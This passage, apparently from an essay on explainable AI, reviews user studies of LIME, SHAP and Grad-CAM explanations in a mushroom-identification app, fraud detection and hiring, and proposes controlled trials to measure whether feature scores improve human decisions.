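People who could see the tree predicted the network's output for the mushrooms correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights and 50% for guessing. The researchers had chosen cases in which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who applied either explanation perfectly would have scored about 90%. The weights group therefore failed to use much of the information they had, presumably because adding up several products mentally is hard.

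Weights had an advantage when people had to remember the explanation. Accuracy in the tree group fell to 63.9% for both mushrooms and wine, but the weights group still reached 72.3% for wine. When people had to change one feature of a wine to flip the prediction, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. The researchers found no significant difference on this task for mushrooms. They suggest that the tree did well at predicting the mushroom model because it was slightly smaller than the wine tree and because the mushroom features had less linear effects.

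These figures may be too optimistic for ordinary users. The researchers excluded another 300 people, nearly half of those they recruited, for failing a simple comprehension test at the start.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested LIME and SHAP on users and found that SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near the decision boundary, which are some of the cases where people need explanations most. People got better at predicting the model's output when they also saw explanations of misclassified cases and counterfactuals, especially with LIME. This suggests that a few well-chosen explanations, including some of the model's mistakes, are more useful than many explanations of easy cases.

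### A virtual mushroom hunt

A forager who only wants to know whether to pick a mushroom gains little from being able to predict a model. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) studied this decision in an online experiment with 410 people, reported in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*. Participants imagined collecting mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app called Forestly, which used a neural network to identify mushrooms from photographs. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species, with the probability and edibility of each, and gave an overall edibility score.

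The experiment had four groups.

| | No explanations of predictions | Explanations of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction to the AI | app only | app and explanations |
| Introduction to how the AI works | app and introduction | app, introduction and explanations |

The explanations combined a set of similar photographs (nearest neighbours) with a Grad-CAM map, which uses gradients to highlight the regions of the photograph that influenced the prediction. For each mushroom, participants decided whether it was edible and whether they would pick it, and then rated their trust in the app. The researchers used only species with look-alikes and deliberately included some wrong predictions.

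People who saw explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and their trust better matched the app's reliability. The introduction to the AI did not affect performance, and the researchers were surprised to find that knowledge of mushrooms or of AI did not either.

*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, by the JKU VDS Lab at Johannes Kepler University Linz, describes how the team repeated its experiment at an art festival in 2021. Visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest and used a tablet to scan ten model mushrooms. Of 466 visitors, 328 provided usable data. Those who saw explanations again made more correct decisions, but some of the earlier results about trust and ratings of the app did not appear again. The effect on decisions is therefore better established than the effect on how people say they feel about the app.

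These results don't show that a list of feature scores would help, because Forestly explained classifications of photographs. A Grad-CAM map is roughly the image equivalent of feature scores, but many festival visitors told the researchers that they had mostly looked at the similar photographs, which contain no scores.

Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues then tested each type of explanation separately with 501 people. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, they report that similar photographs improved decisions the most and that Grad-CAM maps may be less useful than people expect. A third type, which related highlighted regions to concepts, had mixed effects. All the explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong prediction or to trust a correct one. For example, a map that highlights only the background is a good reason for doubt. But the team had selected the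 photographs to include such cases, which may be rarer in a real forest.

For tabular data, the equivalent of the most successful explanation would be a few similar mushrooms shown with their known classes. This needs a definition of similarity, but the user doesn't have to interpret a Shapley value.

### Professionals

The closest test of feature scores on tabular data comes from fraud detection. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional fraud analysts at the financial company Feedzai approved or declined real past transactions. The researchers already knew which ones were fraudulent. The analysts always saw the transaction details and the model's score for the whole transaction, and sometimes also an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a program based on Saabas's method for trees. None of the three improved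 the analysts' decisions compared with the model's score alone.

A plausible reason for this is that the analysts could already see the features, and a feature score adds no new evidence about whether the customer committed fraud because it is calculated from the model and the transaction. A score can help only if it shows the analyst that the model has given too much or too little weight to something. An experienced analyst may notice that without the scores, or miss it even with them.

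The same group found that explanations can make decisions worse. Participants did a simplified version of matching research papers with reviewers, in which they had to find the text that best matched a summary. Those who saw highlights from common explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw no highlights, even though most of them thought the highlights were helpful. In one example, SHAP didn't highlight the phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the right text from the others. A method that highlighted similar passages in the two texts improved decisions, although it didn't explain the model.

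In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) studied hiring decisions in five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. They found that explanations did not protect people from the effects of wrong advice.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 27 articles about classification tasks. People with both AI advice and explanations did better on average than people with no help (4,589 participants), but that comparison can't separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the advice. Compared with advice alone, explained advice brought only a small additional gain (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still.

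Haag found no significant difference between feature scores, counterfactuals and examples. Examples helped most in the mushroom hunt, but the two results are compatible because an average over many tasks can hide a difference in one of them. Given Haag's result, designers can't assume that examples are always the best choice.

### Catching the model's errors

Overall accuracy may not reveal an important change in how people use a model. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 mushrooms correctly, and people make decisions about the mushrooms with and without feature scores.

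| | Correct decisions when the model is right | Correct decisions when the model is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction only | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| prediction and scores | 77 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 80 |

The total is the same, but people who see scores follow the model more often, whether or not it is right. They reject fewer correct predictions and miss five more errors. If those errors are poisonous mushrooms that the model called edible, the scores make the app more dangerous. A study that reported only the totals would show no effect from the scores.

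A list of scores can easily cause this, because it looks like a reason for the prediction even when the prediction is wrong. SHAP's sum rule also holds for wrong predictions, so their explanations are as complete as those of correct ones. The scores can help a person notice an error only if that person knows enough to recognise a bad reason, such as a high score for a feature that has nothing to do with poison.

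### Scores for the people who build models

Defenders of feature scores can accept most of these results and still argue that the scores are mainly for developers. Haag excluded explanations that developers use for diagnosis, so the small average gain does not measure how much scores help with diagnosis. Unlike foragers and fraud analysts, developers can check a suspicious score by changing the input and running the model again. A misleading score is also less dangerous for developers, who may lose a few minutes, than for foragers, who may eat a poisonous mushroom.

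Explanations have revealed faults such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" and the design flaw in the molecule network. These successes show that scores can help developers, but not how often, because researchers have little reason to publish cases in which they looked at the scores and missed a fault. Faults like the one with "Posting" are also easy to recognise, because the feature is obviously irrelevant. If a mushroom classifier relied on a column of record numbers, a high score for that column would reveal the fault. But if someone had entered many of the spore prints wrongly, a high score for the spore print would look normal.

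Chen and Talwalkar cite a 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues that casts doubt on the defenders' claim. Its title says that explanations "may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation", meaning a misleading pattern that the developer doesn't suspect. If this is generally true, scores are better for confirming a suspicion than for finding a fault. That would still be useful, but a developer who suspects a specific fault can often test for it directly, as in the LIME tutorial, where the foul odour of mushroom 137 is replaced.

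### A trial that would settle the question

Chen and Talwalkar recommend choosing a specific use first, then selecting the explanations and sensible alternatives, and finally testing them on the people who would use them. To test the effect on decisions, a good trial could randomly assign professionals to five groups and give them all the same past cases with known outcomes.

| What the group sees besides the case | What the comparison would reveal |
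|---|---|
| nothing | how well people do alone |
| the prediction | what the model's advice adds |
| the prediction and its feature scores | what the scores add to the advice |
| the prediction and scores from a different case | whether any convincing-looking list has the same effect |
| the prediction and the most similar past cases | whether a simpler aid works better |

The group with the wrong scores matters because any list of reasons, even a wrong one, may make people slow down and think, or trust the model more. If this group did as well as the group with the correct scores, any improvement would not be due to the content of the scores. Misleading professionals in this way is acceptable only because they would be deciding past cases, so their decisions would have no consequences.

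The researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions, so they need enough incorrect ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an online experiment, the AI gave wrong advice in four of each participant's 15 tasks. A classifier that is 99.97% accurate would make only about three errors in 10,000 cases. But people may become less careful when errors are rare, so a trial with many errors could overestimate how many they would catch in practice.

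Such a trial would have to be large. If professionals were right 80% of the time with the prediction alone, detecting an improvement to 83% would take about 2,600 decisions in each group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At 50 cases per person, each group would need at least 52 professionals, and probably more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. This helps explain why researchers so often test students and online volunteers instead. A small study that finds no improvement also can't rule out a modest one.

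Debugging needs a separate trial. Researchers could give developers a set of trained models, some with a hidden fault, and let only half of the developers use feature scores. Every developer should be able to change inputs and rerun the models, since that is how they would debug without scores. The researchers would count the faults each group found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Some of the hidden faults should be in plausible columns, such as wrongly entered spore prints, because a trial with only absurd features would overstate how much the scores help.
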